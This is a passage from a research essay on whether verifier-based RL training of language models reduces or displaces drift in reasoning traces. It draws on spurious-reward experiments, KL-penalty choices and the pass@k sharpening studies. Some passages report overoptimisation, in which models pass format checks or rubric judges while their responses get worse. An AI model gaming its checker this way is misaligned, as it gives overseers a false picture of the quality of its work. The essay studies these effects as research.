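The random-reward experiments on Qwen models help to show what happens to parts of a trace that a verifier ignores. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. Apart from correct answers, they rewarded agreement with the model's own most common answer before training, agreement with answers known to be wrong, the presence of an answer box, or nothing at all (each response had a 50% chance of a reward). They also tracked how often the model reasoned by writing Python code, which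 it could not run. These are results on the 500 problems of MATH-500:

| Reward | Accuracy after 150 steps | Problems answered with code |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 65% |
| Correct answer | 78.2% | 47% |
| Most common answer | 76.4% | 72% |
| Wrong answer | 73.6% | 86% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% |
| Answer box present | 71.4% | 93% |

With random rewards, the share of responses that used code rose from 65% to 82% and later reached 95.6%, although the reward favoured no style. With correct rewards, code use rose sharply at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

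The extra code helped, so it mostly wasn't drift. Shao and colleagues found that before training, the model was right 61% of the time when it used code and 28% when it didn't. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Qwen2.5-7B, a more general model, was less accurate when it used code, and training on correct answers made it use code less often.

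Accurate rewards select against styles that make answers worse, which is a point in favour of verifiers. But when a style is unrelated to correctness, an accurate reward carries no information about it. For such styles, training with a perfect verifier is much like training with random rewards, and the random-reward runs show that a habit can still spread.

Shao and colleagues first left the mechanism open, but their February 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping. When they removed clipping, the steady rise in code disappeared over 650 steps, and accuracy rose or fell by chance depending on the random seed. Others disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes clipping under random rewards as mainly changing entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorised answers that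 the training brings out, and locates the change in particular layers of the network. However, it identifies memorised questions partly by whether the model got them right only after training, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Clipping can't explain every case. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a clip ratio of 10 for the first stage of reinforcement learning, which let a token's probability rise to 11 times its old value before clipping applied, so clipping probably had little effect on R1's traces.

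### What goes with the KL penalty

However good the verifier is, dropping the penalty removes a force on the wording of the traces.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) write in *Scaling Up RL* that verifiable rewards avoid the weaknesses of learned reward models, such as a bias toward wordy answers. They still kept the penalty, because without one their policy's entropy collapsed early in training, which left it with little variety to learn from. They think dropping the penalty suits a base model that has had no fine-tuning, but they started from a distilled R1 model that could already write coherent traces and wanted to preserve that ability.

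Their penalty was tiny, with a β of 0.0001. If an 8,000-token response diverges from the reference by an average of 0.05 per token, the total divergence is 400 and the penalty is 0.04, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct maths answer. This penalty did not keep the traces under control. All the rewards came from rule-based checks, but the third of their eight consecutive runs went on until responses suddenly became much longer, mainly because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop. The team had just added instruction-following questions, which may have caused this. To fix it, they penalised responses that didn't end properly, and length then fell modestly.

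This is one of the clearest cases of runaway length under verifiable rewards. The developers noticed the problem by tracking response length. They remedied it by changing the reward to cover something it had left out, not by making the verifier more accurate.

The Nvidia team also reset the reference model several times, as DeepSeek did on a schedule with R1-Zero. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty grew to dominate the loss and slowed learning. They usually reset the reference when test scores fell or stopped improving, and sometimes after a sudden jump in KL divergence. Such a jump could mean that the traces are changing, and a reset returns the measured divergence to zero without undoing the change.

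Moving the reference policy during training weakens the penalty for drifting from the original model. In an ideal run, each stretch of training between reference updates multiplies the probability of a response by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient, and then rescales. After *m* stretches the factor is *e*<sup>*mr*/β</sup>, the same as for a single run with a coefficient of β/*m*. R1-Zero had 26 stretches with a β of 0.001, so its penalty was equivalent to one with a fixed reference and a β of about 0.00004. Both values are so low that the difference between them has almost no effect on the ideal policy's accuracy.

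The effect on wording could be larger. Suppose a quirk of the algorithm raises the odds of one phrasing over an equally good one by half in each stretch. After 26 stretches, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5<sup>26</sup>, or about 38,000. That is a change of 10.5 in the log odds relative to a fixed reference, but never more than about 0.4 relative to the moving one. If the direction were random in each stretch, most of the changes would cancel out and the typical factor would be about 8. A moving reference therefore leaves a model most exposed to small biases that always push the same way.

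### Evidence that training stays close to the base model

There is good evidence that models often don't drift far, and none of the above proves that they do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, either by imitation or by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. When the two groups performed equally well on the new task, the GRPO models had moved much less from the original model and kept nearly all of their other abilities, while the imitation models had lost a good deal of theirs.

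The reason seems to be that the model learns from its own responses. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, on the science questions, training only on the model's own correct responses worked about as well as GRPO. An imitation method that added wrong examples from another model did about as badly as ordinary imitation. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, training on the model's own responses leads to the policy closest to the starting point among all those that are always right.

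That closest policy is the base model with its wrong answers removed. If the base model is right with probability *p*, the KL divergence between the two is log(1/*p*). This is 0.7 if the base model is right half the time and 6.9 if it is right one time in a thousand. The closest policy can therefore be far from the base model when the task is new, which fits Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that new tasks cause the most language drift.

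The result supports verifiers less than it appears to, because it compares reinforcement learning with imitation, and a model trained against a learned reward model also learns from its own responses. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured forgetting on standard benchmarks and did not examine the wording of traces. Right-or-wrong rewards do have one advantage here, because they score all correct responses equally. Suppose a base model has 1,000 equally likely responses to a question and 100 are correct. With a verifier, the optimal policy closest to the base model keeps all 100, at a divergence of log 10, or 2.3. If a reward model gives every response a different score and there is no penalty for divergence, the optimal policy always writes the highest-scoring response, at a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9. This is a good reason to expect less drift with verifiers, though actual training often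 narrows the range of responses further than the optimal policy requires.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models on pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained with verifiers did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In this pattern, known as sharpening, training makes a model more likely to give good responses it could already write, but the model loses some of the rarer ones.

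Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. The base model predicted the trained model's responses about as well as its own more typical responses. This counts against the idea that training with verifiers routinely produces language that is foreign to the base model. But the test used only two problems, with 16 responses from each model, and a few strange words may barely change an average. Ten words in a 1,000-token trace could each have a one-in-a-million probability and raise the perplexity by only about 15%.

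Sharpening is also compatible with drift. Llama could already reason in English before training made it abandon Ukrainian, and R1-Zero's base model already mixed languages. An existing habit can become a problem when training amplifies it, and the loss of variety is itself a change that the reward didn't specify. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats sharpening as a choice of objective. If training rewards at least one success in *k* attempts, the value of *k* controls how much the model narrows, even with the same verifier.

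A KL penalty does not reliably prevent the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower. This conflicts with Nvidia's results, perhaps because the starting models differed, and neither paper settles the question.

*ProRL*, another 2025 paper by members of the Nvidia team, is the main reply to Yue and colleagues. Sullivan and Koller cite it for the finding that models can develop new behaviour when they train for long enough on unfamiliar tasks. The long run in *Scaling Up RL* used about 16,000 GPU hours and improved scores by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, since the starting model kept putting answers in a box when the instructions asked for tags. The scores are also averages over single attempts, so they are not enough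 by themselves to counter the pass@*k* results.

The two sides are easier to reconcile on drift than on ability. In short runs on problems the base model can sometimes solve, the traces should mostly stay close to what it would have written. Long runs on new problems put more pressure on the policy to change and allow more time for it, and developers have tended to loosen or reset the penalty in such runs. Frontier training looks more like the second case, so evidence from small models and short runs is a poor guide to how far a frontier model's traces will drift.

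### Comparing the two kinds of reward directly

The obvious test is to train the same base model with each kind of reward and compare the traces. Nobody seems to have done this cleanly, but a few experiments come close.

*Tulu 3* compared training on verifiable rewards alone with training on verifiable rewards plus a reward model's scores. Verifiable rewards alone worked better, and adding the scores seemed to introduce noise. *Tulu 3* also tested several strengths of KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, the model moved further from its starting point, but this did not necessarily earn more verifiable reward on the maths tasks. The paper also reports overoptimisation, as models that moved further generally had lower average scores across benchmarks. The exception was the comparison of reward types, where the model that moved furthest had the highest average.

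The paper that gave RLVR its name reported overoptimisation with verifiable rewards. Some of the examples involved prompts with constraints, such as a required format, where a model can satisfy the check and still write a poor response. The paper's comparison of a verifier alone with a verifier plus a reward model is weaker evidence about drift. It never tested the reward model alone, used tasks chosen because a program can check them, and judged the results by benchmark scores.

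DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero allow another rough comparison because they share a base model. On Li and colleagues' Chinese maths problems, the share of non-Chinese text was about ten times as high for R1-Zero as for V3, whose training included human preferences. But V3 had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which could easily account for the difference.

There is a deeper problem with all such comparisons. Learned reward models usually score the whole response, while verifiers usually check only the answer, so an experiment that swaps one for the other changes two things at once. DeepSeek used all four combinations at some point in training R1-Zero and R1:

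| | Scores only what follows the trace | Scores the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Check of the final answer | Language consistency reward |
| Learned reward model | Helpfulness model | Safety model |

The language consistency reward is a simple program, yet it kept a distilled model's traces in one language. Whether a reward scores the traces may therefore affect them more than whether a program or a neural network computes it, although scoring traces has its own risks.

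### Eliminated, displaced or reduced?

The strongest conclusion anyone might draw is that verifiers eliminate drift. The Nvidia run alone is enough to rule that out.

The rival view is that verifiers move drift from the scored answer to the unscored trace. This is true in the weak sense that any remaining drift must be in the trace, since an answer such as "77" has no room to become wordy or change language. The stronger claim is that preventing drift in the answer causes more of it in the trace. No experiment here shows this. If it were true, traces would drift more with a verifier than with a learned reward model that also scored only the answer, but nobody has compared the two.

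The third possibility is that verifiers reduce drift in answers, while drift in the traces depends on other choices. This fits the evidence best. In several experiments, the traces changed even though the answer check stayed the same. Removing length normalisation stopped most of the late growth in length. Adding harder problems switched Qwen's reasoning from Korean to English. Alternating with a weaker partner made traces more predictable with almost no loss of accuracy. If the verifier determined how much traces drift, these changes should have made little difference.

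Even the claim about answers is well supported only for short answers that a program can match exactly. When a judge scores open-ended answers with a rubric, the answers can get worse while their scores rise.

An experiment could distinguish displacement from the third possibility by filling in DeepSeek's table properly, training one base model four ways on the same questions, with the same algorithm and KL penalty, and comparing the traces at equal accuracy. If the traces in the left-hand column drift equally whichever kind of reward scored the answer, displacement is wrong. Each version would need several random seeds to rule out chance.
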